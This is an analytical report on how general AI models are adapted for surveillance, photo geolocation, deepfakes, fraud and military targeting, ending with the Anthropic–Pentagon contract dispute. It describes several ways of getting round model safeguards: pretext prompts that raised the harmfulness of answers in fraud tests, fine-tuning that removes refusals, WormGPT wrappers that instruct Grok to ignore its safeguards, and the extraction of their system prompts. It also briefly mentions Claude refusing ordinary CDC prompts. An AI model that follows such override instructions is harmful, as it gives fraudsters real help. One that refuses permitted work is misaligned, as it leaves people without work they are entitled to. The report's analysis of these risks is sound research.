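Other defences change the photo before its owner posts it. Shi and colleagues' tool, GeoShift, chooses a false location with similar scenery and edits a few details to match, for example by replacing a road sign. With GPT-5-mini as the attacker, the share of photos it located to within 1 km fell from 17 to 2.5 per cent. Removing the clues without replacing them lowered the share only to 10.9 per cent, presumably because the model could use whatever was left.

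Wu and colleagues' tool, GeoCloak, combines edits with faint patterns that disrupt a model's processing of the image. It reduced average accuracy at naming the city from 41.2 to 9.9 per cent. In their tests, it still worked against an attacker who fine-tuned a model on protected photos. Wang and colleagues used an image generator to make subtler changes throughout the photo, which reduced the share of guesses within 1 km of the true location to below 5 per cent, including on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

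These reductions are large, but the tools protect only the photos people run through them, not photos already online or ones a friend posts unedited. GeoCloak typically takes eight minutes and costs 32 cents an image, which is a lot to ask of someone sharing forty holiday pictures. It also needs the true location, so a user who runs it on a commercial model must give that company the information the tool is meant to hide. Adding a false road sign may be fine for a holiday album, but it makes the photo useless as evidence.

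### What remains for a control on fine-tuning?

A licence requirement for anyone who fine-tunes a model to locate photographs would have covered PIGEON, but it would not cover someone who uploads a neighbour's selfie to a general chatbot. Hosted models already locate ordinary photos with signs and shops in them as well as PIGEON does, or better, so releasing its weights today might add little risk for such photos.

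Such a licence could still matter for scenes where general models do badly, and for people who use fine-tuning to remove refusals. But most of the risk now comes from how models are used. Grainge and colleagues observe that the models' many purposes make their use hard to regulate. A request to locate a photo looks the same whether it comes from a stalker or from someone sorting old family pictures. The provider of a hosted model is more likely to spot abuse in a pattern of requests, such as one account uploading fifty photos of the same woman.

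### How much computer vision is surveillance?

Photo location is one small part of computer vision, the field that develops software to interpret images. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature* in 2025) examined how far the whole field contributes to surveillance. The study used more than 19,000 papers from the field's leading conference, dating from 1990 to 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cite them.

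Six people closely read 100 papers and 100 patents, having randomly drawn ten pairs of a paper and a patent citing it for each year of the 2010s. According to Nature Asia's press release on the study (2025), 90 per cent of the papers and 86 per cent of the patents extracted data relating to humans. Only 1 per cent of each dealt solely with non-human data, and the rest used general terms such as "images" or "objects".

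For the full collection, the team counted a patent as surveillance if it contained any of a list of keywords. Among papers cited by patents, the share cited by at least one surveillance patent rose from 50 per cent in the 1990s to 79 per cent in the 2010s, and the number of these papers grew more than fivefold. One of the lead researchers, quoted by Trinity College Dublin, where she works, said they had found "pervasive and normalised surveillance".

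One objection to the study is that extracting data about people isn't the same as surveillance. A car that brakes for pedestrians has to detect them, but it doesn't need to identify them or keep a record. The study's categories are also wide. Eighteen of the 90 papers counted because they analysed spaces such as homes, offices and roads, and one of the study's examples is a method for dividing a scene into objects, illustrated with a picture of an office. The patent keywords include "hand", "office" and "street", so a phrase such as "on the other hand" could produce a false match, although the team checked ten patents for every word and dropped unreliable ones such as "store".

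Kalluri and colleagues define surveillance more broadly than the objection does, as gathering or attending to data that someone could connect to other people. They argue that the mere possibility of being watched makes people censor themselves. They found that none of the 200 documents guaranteed that the data would stay under the control of the person it described. Wording can also hide uses as well as exaggerate them. One paper never mentioned people in its text, but tiny print in a figure listed "person" and "person sitting" among its "objects".

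CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used a narrower definition that covered tasks such as facial recognition, crowd counting and recognising the same person in different pictures. Papers on these tasks made up less than 10 per cent of English-language computer vision research from 2015 to 2019. The most common tasks were general ones that could improve many applications.

The two results are compatible, because CSET counted research aimed at tasks useful for watching people, while Kalluri and colleagues counted research that could be applied to people at all. The Kalluri sample contains only papers that patents cite, and a patent doesn't prove that anyone built the product. The 90 per cent figure is therefore good evidence that most vision research cited in patents can be applied to people, but weak evidence that most of it has been. A control on the research itself would have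 to draw a line somewhere between these two definitions, which give very different counts. A rule on specific practices, such as the EU's ban on some uses of biometrics, avoids that problem.

### The "Peer Review" case

Language models can do a different kind of surveillance by reading what people write. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned and that probably originated in China. OpenAI named the group "Peer Review" because its members spent much of their time promoting and reviewing surveillance tools.

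The account operators used ChatGPT to write what looked like sales pitches for a tool called the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". According to these pitches, the tool collected posts from sites such as X, Facebook, Telegram and Reddit, and looked for discussions of Chinese politics, especially calls to attend human-rights protests. The operators claimed that they passed the results to Chinese embassies, and to agents who were watching protests abroad, for example in Britain, Germany and the United States. OpenAI could not verify any of these claims.

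One account also used ChatGPT to correct code that appeared to be for the monitoring tool. The code referred most often to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, run through Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machine. The same account mentioned models from Alibaba and DeepSeek, but OpenAI did not identify either company's models as the ones the tool ran on.

At least two models were involved. The operators used ChatGPT to help write and sell the software, and apparently meant Llama to analyse the posts. OpenAI saw no sign that the tool itself ran on its models, and doesn't know whether anyone deployed it. But the operators also used ChatGPT directly to translate and analyse screenshots, some of which showed announcements of Uyghur rights protests in Western cities.

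OpenAI mentions no fine-tuning of any of these models. The code referred to Llama by the name that Ollama gives to the standard version, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the operators used the model unchanged. Llama could already sort posts by topic and summarise them. Like Palantir's battlefield assistant, the tool would probably have fallen outside a rule that covered only people who modify models.

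OpenAI's policies prohibit using its models for unauthorised monitoring of individuals, and it could enforce this by banning the operators' accounts because they ran on its servers. The ban stopped the operators from using OpenAI's models for translation and programming help, but it had no effect on any copy of Llama they had already downloaded.

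## How are general models adapted for fraud and impersonation?

A general image generator can draw a convincing stranger, and it may be able to draw a film star whose face was in its training data, but that data probably didn't include the user's neighbour. Fine-tuning can add the neighbour's face. The output is a deepfake, a synthetic picture, video or recording in which an identifiable person appears to do or say something they never did. The best evidence on how people adapt models for this concerns sexual images, because the people who make these models often share them openly. Evidence on fraud is more limited because criminals have good reason to hide their tools.

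### Counting the models

Hawkins and colleagues, at the Oxford Internet Institute, searched two model-sharing sites: Civitai, which specialises in image generation, and Hugging Face, which hosts models of every kind. On Civitai they collected every model whose uploader had tagged it "Celebrity", 34,439 in all, with 14.9 million downloads between them. The first appeared in November 2022, the month the site opened, and users added almost 2,400 in December 2024 alone. Four in five of the models were LoRA adapters.

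The tag covers a broader range of people than its name suggests. More than 1,000 of the models also had an Instagram tag, and one of these depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there. About half of the 2,804 uploader accounts had shared a single model, while one had shared 975.

The researchers searched both sites for models whose names included Stable Diffusion or Flux, two popular families of open-weight image generators. After dropping little-used models and plain copies, they read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349 by hand. They judged that 2,083 of these imitated identifiable people, 96 per cent of them women. Later papers sometimes apply that percentage to all 35,000 models, as *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) does. Most uploaders in the larger set gave no gender, but 6,883 used the tag "female"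 and only 99 used "male", so the true figure for that set is probably similar.

For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues did not run any of the models and relied on names, tags, descriptions and download counts. This method shows what uploaders offered and how often people downloaded it, but not what they made with it, since one download might lead to no pictures or to ten thousand. It is also a poor guide to sexual intent. Uploaders tagged 14.5 per cent of the celebrity models "sexy" and only 46 models "nsfw" (not safe for work), but Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to leave such tags off. The method also misses models that people trained at home and kept to themselves.

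In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) found 23,947 image models on eight sites with descriptions advertising something that the sites' own rules restrict, mostly sexual content. They tested 170 of these models alongside 18 of the general models they came from. On prompts that matched a model's advertised purpose, the adapted models averaged a harm score of 3.42 out of 5, compared with 3.07 for the general models. This modest increase suggests that the general models could already produce much of this material. But another AI model did the scoring, and none of the scores measured likeness to a particular person, which is what an adapter trained on one face adds.

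Only 935 of the models that Wang and colleagues found imitated real people. They searched for words that advertise harm, so they could have missed models labelled only with, for example, an actress's name. The low count therefore doesn't mean that the number of such models has fallen sharply since 2024.

### From twenty photographs to one

An adapter can learn a face from as few as 20 pictures, although some of the most popular adapters used about 200. It needs so few because the general model was trained on pictures of millions of people from different angles and in different light, so it can already show how a face changes when someone turns their head. The adapter only has to store what sets one person apart from the rest, and a good home computer can train it. Because the training requires pictures of the target, people with many photographs online, such as actresses, were the easiest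 targets.

Newer tools need one photograph and no training on the victim. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, explain that once someone has fine-tuned an open-weight model to produce a type of sexual image or video, other users can apply it to anyone they have a picture of. They studied a board on the anonymous forum 4chan for 41 days in early 2026 and identified 24,105 sexual deepfakes. Of these, 55.8 per cent targeted people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7 per cent in earlier research.

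The comparison overstates the change, because one of the main marketplaces in the earlier research accepted only celebrities as targets. The software that sorted the pictures was also only 88 per cent accurate on a test set. Still, the forum's shared models support the account. Among sexual adapters made to imitate one person, 98.6 per cent depicted female celebrities, so those adapters can't explain the majority of targets, who were not famous.

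A rule against models of real people would therefore cover most of what Hawkins and colleagues counted, but it would give a schoolteacher little protection because the model used against her isn't made to depict a particular person. Fine-tuning isn't always necessary. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate that users of Grok, xAI's hosted model, made 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children.

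### Written rules and what the sites hosted

Hugging Face already prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people in it when Hawkins and colleagues searched the site. They still found almost 200 models of identifiable people, and none of the descriptions they examined mentioned consent. People could report a model, but the researchers saw little sign that Hugging Face looked for violations itself.

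Civitai prohibited showing real people "in any mature or suggestive context", but this rule applied to pictures on the site and not to what a model could produce after someone downloaded it. An uploader could comply by illustrating the model with fully clothed examples. The site enforced its ban on photorealistic models of children much better. The researchers found no such models, and Civitai reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material, so it could screen uploads when it chose to.

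Civitai also let users offer small payments, called bounties, for models and pictures they wanted. Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 of these requests from October 2023 to January 2025 and found 323 for depictions of real people, 289 of them women. Civitai banned such requests in August 2024, but they were still appearing when the researchers wrote their paper. A notice that only non-sexual images were allowed appeared on 86 per cent of the non-sexual requests for real people and 58 per cent of the sexual ones. In four cases the requester claimed to be the person depicted or that person's spouse, in one case only after other users had objected, and Civitai had no procedure for checking these claims.

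In April 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned several kinds of extreme content. It also stopped people earning money from depictions of real people and made those depictions harder to find (404 Media, *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*). The site still lost its card processor, and card payments were due to stop on 23 May (404 Media, *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*). That month, Civitai banned all models made to imitate real people, which it attributed partly to new regulation in the United States and Europe (404 Media, *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*).

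One of the new American laws was the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. It covers both real and computer-generated intimate images and requires sites that host users' content to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request (Rosenfeld and Myers, 2025, *2025 Take It Down Act*). But the act deals with published images, and an adapter is a file of numbers, so a victim who finds a model of herself may have no picture to report. Britain, which had already outlawed sharing such images, went further in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 by making it illegal to create them or ask someone else to.

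### Did removal work?

Removal worked on Civitai's own pages but much less well elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found 997 models on an archive site after Civitai had removed them, which was 12 per cent of the restricted models they found in the archive. A large batch of Civitai models had arrived there on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. The 997 include only models that survived, so the share of removed models that the archive saved can't be calculated from this figure.

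Cui and colleagues found that almost all the sexual models recommended on the 4chan board were available through one archive. Of the models in that archive, 63 per cent had disappeared from their original site at least once and could still be downloaded. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) reports a brief rise in the sharing of models and guides on 4chan in July and August 2025. It treats this as a possible sign that users had moved there after Civitai's ban, though the rise came two months after the ban and could have other causes.

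Many of the archived files are on Hugging Face, whose rules prohibit them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* traced models from Civitai to copies there. Wang and colleagues counted 942 collections of such files, including some models of fictional characters. Because 80 per cent had a blank description or none, they are hard to spot for a site that relies on user reports. But only 424 accounts had uploaded them, few enough for the company to review one by one.

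*Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes tests by a European watchdog in which seven of nine top image tools on the site would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt. *12 celebrity deepfake websites seized by Manhattan DA* (Bradbury, 2026) reports that in September the district attorney seized 12 websites with deepfake videos of some 1,200 people.

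The bans made these models harder to find and less profitable, which probably deters casual users. None of these studies measured whether people made fewer deepfakes afterwards. But the surviving copies show that screening models before they go online is more useful than deleting them later.

### One recording, two phone calls

Voice cloning, much like copying a face, adapts a general model to one person. A speech model trained on thousands of people has already learned how to pronounce words and where speakers pause, so to imitate one person it needs only what is distinctive about that voice, such as its pitch and accent. A developer can fine-tune the model on recordings of the person, but many newer systems instead use a short sample provided at the moment of use.

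In March 2024 OpenAI described Voice Engine, a model that can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. Doctors in Rhode Island used it to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour, taking the sample from a video she had recorded for a school project. A criminal could use a video that a student has posted online to imitate the student's voice, then phone the student's grandmother and ask for bail money. Both uses would involve the same model and adaptation, and possibly the same recording, but they differ in whether the speaker consented and who hears the imitation.

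OpenAI limited Voice Engine to a small group of partners and required them to get the speaker's consent. A provider can check consent by asking the speaker to read a new sentence aloud, which stops someone who has only a stolen clip. But it also stops a patient who can no longer speak and has only old recordings, so a clinic needs another way to confirm consent, such as a doctor who vouches for the patient. People can run an open-weight voice model themselves, without a provider checking for consent.

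### The UK fraud tests

Much fraud still relies on written messages and invented life stories, which language models can produce. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has tried to measure how much they help fraudsters. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts about romance scams, impersonation of a chief executive and identity theft, written with advice from police and policy experts. Each scenario has three versions, for a lone criminal without technical skills, a lone criminal with them, and an organised group.

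The prompts followed each fraud through six stages, from planning to reaching more victims, with a question and a follow-up at every stage. One set stated the criminal purpose openly, while another asked for the same information under a pretext, such as preparing a talk on security. The team ran more than 20,000 evaluations on 14 models, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers from 1 to 6 on two scales. "Actionability" measured whether an answer was ready to use in a fraud, and "information access" measured whether it gave more than a web search would. For that comparison, the team used experts' estimates of what a search would find instead of running searches, which Mai and colleagues list as a limitation.

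The models gave little help overall. On actionability, 88.5 per cent of answers scored 1 or 2, meaning a refusal or generic information, and 5.6 per cent scored 4 or more, meaning material ready for use. The share scoring 4 or more rose to 22.5 per cent for the two "uncensored" models, which were open-weight models fine-tuned to stop refusing. These models were only slightly better at supplying information, with 10.7 per cent of answers scoring 4 or more on information access, compared with 7.5 per cent overall.

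A weak model can be more useful to a criminal than a strong one that refuses to help. With the disguised prompts, an uncensored Llama with 8 billion weights had the highest average actionability score, 3.26, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, 1.45. The pretext raised scores by an average of 0.86 points for actionability and 1.2 for information. The criminal's skill level made almost no difference, and neither did the simple jailbreaks the team tried (instructions meant to switch off a model's safeguards).

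AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* concludes that safety training, not capability, determines the risk. The results point that way, but the team didn't test the original versions of the uncensored models, so it can't separate the effect of removing refusals from other differences between models. AISI also states that the high-scoring answers came almost entirely from open-weight models with weakened or missing safeguards. The two uncensored models made up about one in fifteen of the set-ups tested. If each set-up got the same number of prompts, they produced only about a quarter of the ready-to-use answers, and models that nobody had deliberately uncensored produced the rest.

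Some of the grading is also odd. When asked for realistic backstories for dating profiles, one uncensored model advised the user, "Don't try to create a fake persona or backstory", but the answer still got a 4 for actionability.

The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, and some others date from 2024. Very few answers reached the two highest grades for actionability, which required a tool that could carry out tasks with little or no human direction. This result is the most likely to be out of date, because models have since become much better at working on their own. The tests also don't measure whether victims would fall for the messages. Mai and colleagues mention a separate experiment by Heiding and Lermen in which AI-written phishing emails deceived 11 per cent of older volunteers.

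AISI notes that it tested only text, although many new frauds use synthetic images, audio or video. For example, on the image-model sites, Wang and colleagues found 40 pornographic and deepfake models whose pages advertised a service for creating social-media accounts in bulk, attracting followers and making money from them. The pages listed the same contact details, so one group was probably using the models as advertising.

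### WormGPT and its successors

Criminals can also rent a chatbot that someone else has adapted, or claims to have adapted. The best-known is WormGPT, which went on sale on a hacking forum in June 2023 for €60 to €100 a month. Its makers shut it down in August 2023, on the day a journalist identified one of them. *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025) traces it to GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021 with 6 billion weights. GPT-J came out before developers routinely trained models to refuse harmful requests, so WormGPT's makers may have had few refusals to remove. Simonovich gives no evidence about whether they trained it further.

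Other sellers have since reused the name. Simonovich, of the security company Cato Networks, got access to two later versions through Telegram and tricked each into revealing its system prompt, the hidden instructions a chatbot receives before the user's message. The version advertised in February 2025 was a wrapper around Grok that sent customers' requests to xAI's servers with instructions to ignore Grok's safeguards. There is no sign that anyone fine-tuned it. After the first leak, the seller added instructions not to reveal the prompt, but Simonovich obtained the revised prompt too.

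The other, from October 2024, probably runs on Mixtral, the open-weight model from Mistral AI. Its system prompt included an instruction not to answer like "the standard Mixtral model", and the chatbot gave technical details that match Mixtral's design. Simonovich thinks its makers probably also fine-tuned it on criminal material, but he offers no direct evidence. The prompt is arguably evidence against this, since a fine-tuned model would have less need of an instruction not to behave like the standard one. Chatbots are also unreliable when describing themselves, so the leaked instructions are better evidence than the models' own statements about what they are.

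Information Security Buzz suggests that several of the rival products were probably fakes, sold to cheat other criminals. The number of such products on sale is therefore a poor measure of how many criminals have fine-tuned a model. The more important difference between the two versions Simonovich tested is that xAI can close the Grok seller's account, but nobody can recall a downloaded copy of Mixtral.

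## How do commercial models become tools for military targeting?

Targeting is how armed forces decide what or whom to attack. Analysts search video for vehicles, read intercepted messages, work out what buildings are used for and decide which targets matter most. Commercial models do similar civilian work, such as counting lorries in a depot or summarising a week's emails, so a military can adapt one instead of building its own.

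### From a drone video to a proposed target

Suppose a drone films a lorry beside a barn. An object detector, a model that finds things in pictures, draws a box around the lorry and gives it a label and a confidence score, perhaps "rocket launcher, 0.62". Developers usually train detectors first on everyday photographs, which show many lorries but have no category for rocket launchers. Fine-tuning on labelled drone footage adds the military categories and trains the model to detect vehicles seen from above, half hidden by trees or netting.

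Analysts then look for other evidence about the barn, such as a radio call, a villager's post on social media or last week's satellite image. A language model can translate the messages and summarise the evidence in a paragraph. Fine-tuning can teach it military abbreviations and report formats, and stop it refusing questions about weapons.

An army often finds more possible targets than it can attack, so someone has to rank them. A model can score a vehicle on how certain its identification is, how much of a threat it poses and how soon it is likely to move. Scoring people takes more personal data, such as who they call and where they sleep. Officers should then check each proposed target, estimate the harm to civilians, take legal advice and approve or reject the target.

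If the summary reads "rocket launcher beside barn" but omits the detector's 0.62 confidence score, the officer who approves the strike won't know how uncertain the identification was. The officer may also treat the radio call as independent confirmation, although a model already given the label "rocket launcher" may interpret an ambiguous call to match it.

### ChatBIT, Defense Llama and Ukraine's drones

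The best-known Chinese case is ChatBIT, a model that six researchers described in a research paper. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, reported for Reuters that the researchers had built it on an early version of Meta's Llama with 13 billion weights and fine-tuned it for dialogue and question-answering on military subjects. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers meant ChatBIT to gather and process intelligence, and hoped to extend it later to strategic planning and command decisions.

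The researchers wrote that ChatBIT outperformed some models roughly 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4, but they didn't explain how they measured performance or say whether ChatBIT had been put into service. Reuters couldn't confirm its abilities. Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president at Meta, called its 100,000 military dialogues "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of text fragments used in pre-training. That comparison is a little unfair, because far smaller datasets can change how a model behaves. But she was right to ask what new ability the dialogues had added, and the reported results can't settle that question.

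Pomfret and Pang also found a paper by two researchers at a Chinese state aircraft maker who had used Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming enemy electronics from the air. Another paper described Llama as a tool for "intelligence policing". Together, the papers are good evidence that Chinese military researchers were experimenting with American open-weight models, but no evidence that any of these models had helped choose a target.

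In November 2024, Scale AI, an American company that prepares training data, announced a commercial product called Defense Llama. The company said that it had fine-tuned Llama 3 on military doctrine, the law of armed conflict and Pentagon policy, and that the model was available only to users on controlled US government systems. It suggested using the model to plan operations and study an adversary's weaknesses. In one advertisement, the chatbot recommended guided bombs for destroying a reinforced concrete building while limiting the damage nearby. The Intercept consulted weapons experts, who thought the advice was worthless. The advertisement is a poor test of the product and isn't evidence that any officer planned a strike this way, but it does show what the company expected customers to want.

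In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the radio link as an attack drone nears its target. On some drones, the pilot therefore marks the target on a screen, and software steers the last stretch by tracking it in the camera image. Small open-weight detectors suit this job because they run on a cheap chip aboard the drone, and a developer can quickly retrain one when the enemy changes its camouflage. There is plenty of footage to train on. Reuters reported in December 2024 that one Ukrainian system had collected 2 million hours of drone video. The drones' use in combat is well documented, but their link to any particular civilian model is much less so because manufacturers rarely name the model they started from.

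Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The estimate does not measure whether pilots chose the right targets.

Anthropic's Claude has one of the best-documented military records of any general language model. The US military began using it in 2024 "in connection with various military operations", according to a court order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). iNews24 (2026), a South Korean news site citing the BBC, reported that Claude sorted and analysed information in Palantir's Maven Smart System, a military data platform. This makes a commercial model part of the targeting process, though it doesn't establish that Claude proposed any targets. Public statements are often vaguer. The headline of Fox News' *US military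 confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* adds only that humans make the final decisions.

### Does personal data carry over?

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024), written when most of the evidence still consisted of papers and sales pitches, argued that governments were worrying about the wrong military risk. Policy debates concentrated on whether AI might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These debates led to proposals to restrict the release of model weights or to regulate models above a certain amount of training compute, which almost no existing model had reached. Meanwhile, armed forces were already adapting commercial models for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR).

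Khlaaf and colleagues are mainly concerned about training data. Commercial models learn from personal information that developers scrape from the web or buy from brokers, and attackers can recover some of it by querying the model. Techniques for making a model "unlearn" a person's data can even make that data easier to reconstruct. They conclude that commercial models link data collected for purposes such as advertising to military target lists. An enemy could exploit the same link against the citizens whose data went into the model.

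Khlaaf and colleagues also doubt that commercial models are secure enough for military use. Anyone can publish misleading web pages that a developer may then collect as training data. Armed forces normally demand a record of where critical equipment comes from, but nobody can trace all the data and human labour behind a large model. The researchers therefore recommend keeping personal data out of training, extending restrictions on such data to the models trained on it, and examining whether militaries can build models without commercial ones. They concede that a separate military model would still make mistakes and could leak its training data.

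Their most serious examples come from Gaza, where they write that Israel's Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy systems facilitated many civilian deaths by making fallible predictions from personal data. They state that these systems are not foundation models. The systems are a precedent for how an army might use such predictions, but they aren't evidence of how often a fine-tuned language model would be wrong.

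Later evidence has supported the warning about present uses. Khlaaf and colleagues had to rely partly on proposals, such as a Microsoft pitch to use OpenAI's image generator DALL-E to help military computers recognise battlefield conditions. Two years later, a Pentagon official openly discussed which chatbots Maven users preferred.

The claim about personal data is weaker, because it is offered without an example of an army picking a target using facts that a commercial model had memorised. An intelligence service looking for someone would rather have current phone records than details a model memorised from an old web page. General skills, such as reading Arabic, matching faces or recognising a place from its road signs, seem more likely to carry over to targeting. Removing personal data from training might weaken some of these skills, particularly face matching, but probably not the ability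 to locate photographs. An army could also supply its own personal data when fine-tuning or using the model.

Downloading a model's weights gives an attacker a complete copy to retrain in private. The attacks that Khlaaf and colleagues cite only recover some training examples or part of a model, or train an imitation on its answers. Khlaaf and colleagues therefore go too far when they call debates about publishing weights futile because attackers can extract models through an API.

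Separating military models from commercial ones would help most against tampering and untraceable data. Fine-tuning a special version for the government wouldn't address these risks, because that version inherits the commercial model's data. Separation would also be expensive, since a military would have to repeat the pre-training that makes commercial models useful, and a smaller country might end up with a worse model that made more mistakes.

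### The case for adapting models

The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish between military targets and civilians, and a model trained for the job might do this better than one that isn't, or than a tired analyst. The benefit depends heavily on false alarms, because civilian vehicles usually far outnumber military ones. If a fraction m of vehicles are military, and a detector flags a fraction h of those and a fraction f of civilian ones, then

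$$\text{civilian share of flagged vehicles} = \frac{f(1-m)}{f(1-m)+hm}$$

Suppose a unit scans 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military. A detector that flags 95 per cent of the military vehicles and 2 per cent of the civilian ones produces 95 correct alerts and 198 false ones, so two-thirds of the flagged vehicles are civilian. If fine-tuning on local footage cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.2 per cent, the detector flags about 20 civilian vehicles, or 17 per cent of all flagged vehicles.

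That is a real argument for adaptation, and refusing to fine-tune a detector that an army will use anyway could lead to deaths. But the gain can disappear if the army uses the better detector to search faster. Scanning 100,000 vehicles with the improved version would flag 198 civilian ones, as many as before, and leave officers less time to check each alert. A fair test would therefore count civilians harmed as well as measure the detector's accuracy.

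The other main argument is that countries need to defend themselves. Ukraine is fighting an invasion, and a rule against military adaptation would bind the countries that obey it while their enemies kept retraining whatever models they could download. William Hannas, an analyst at CSET, told Reuters he saw no way to keep China "out of the cookie jar". This is a good reason for democracies to let their armed forces use AI, but it doesn't settle which uses they should allow. Anthropic, for example, accepted intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but refused two other uses.

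### Licence terms on a downloaded copy

Developers can try to control military use through licence terms. When the ChatBIT researchers built their model, Meta's terms for Llama prohibited its use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" and for developing weapons. A Meta director told Pomfret and Pang that any use by the PLA was unauthorised.

On 4 November 2024, three days after their report, Meta announced that it would let US defence and national security agencies use Llama, along with contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Scale AI. It made a similar exception for Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, but kept the general ban for everyone else. Despite the timing, the change was probably not a response to ChatBIT, because Scale AI announced Defense Llama the same day and is unlikely to have built it in three days.

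Meta's original terms prohibited both American and Chinese contractors from building a targeting assistant. After the exception, an American contractor could build one with Meta's permission, so the restriction depended on who was using the model rather than what they used it for.

To enforce such terms, Meta has to learn that someone has broken them, prove that the model came from Llama and find a court with power over the offender. Anyone who downloads the model can rename it and run it on a closed network. Meta learned about ChatBIT's purpose from a published paper, but people working on a secret project wouldn't publish one. Even if Meta had proof, a Chinese court would be unlikely to help.

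Licences do restrain companies that have lawyers, government contracts and a business to protect. Before the exception, Meta's ban was therefore a much bigger obstacle to Lockheed Martin than to the PLA. Licence terms can help a developer control how its business partners use a model, but they do almost nothing to stop a foreign army from using it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had more control over who got its model, because it didn't publish the weights. Since March 2025, the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through Anthropic's partners, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). An incident described in the order helps explain the demand for special versions. In 2025, the ordinary commercial Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers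 for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic allowed more than the company's commercial terms did, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

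Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, Anthropic objected partly to the law itself, which predates the surveillance that AI makes possible. A promise to stay within the law offers less protection if the law already allows the practice. Khlaaf and colleagues had raised a related problem, that governments can buy personal data they would otherwise need a warrant to get from brokers, and use models to draw conclusions from it.

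The Pentagon held that the armed forces, not a supplier, should decide which lawful operations to carry out. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power". Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, wrote that the company could disable or alter Claude during an operation. He also said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two restrictions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon on similar grounds, arguing that a supplier of critical software creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

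Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to accept. He threatened to label the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain label, which the Pentagon formalised in March.

According to the court record, Anthropic had little technical control over Claude Gov. It couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, change a model after delivery or shut one down. A monitoring tool scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores and the tool couldn't block anything. Anthropic therefore had no technical means of enforcing the two restrictions in its contract. In that respect, a hosted model running on a customer's secure systems is much like a downloaded one. Anthropic's remaining leverage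 was over new versions, which it had to train and could decide whether to supply.

The two courts that heard Anthropic's challenges weighed this leverage differently under different laws. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The law in that case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The court also saw no sign that officials really feared sabotage, since they had kept negotiating after the designation and were discussing work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos.

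The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September, under a 2018 law with a broader definition. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the law covers anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. The lack of a remote off switch didn't change the outcome, because the Pentagon will need new versions and Anthropic shapes how each one behaves. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that the next supplier would face the same threat if it refused the Pentagon's demands.

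Henderson's objection matters for any control that depends on developers restricting use. Every developer shapes its model through training, so if that ability and an unwelcome contract term are enough for a security designation, developers that want military customers have a strong reason not to propose such terms. The majority answered that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of its views about AI policy. A government can choose another supplier for that reason, as the California court agreed. It is less clear whether it may also exclude the company's products from the work of other contractors.

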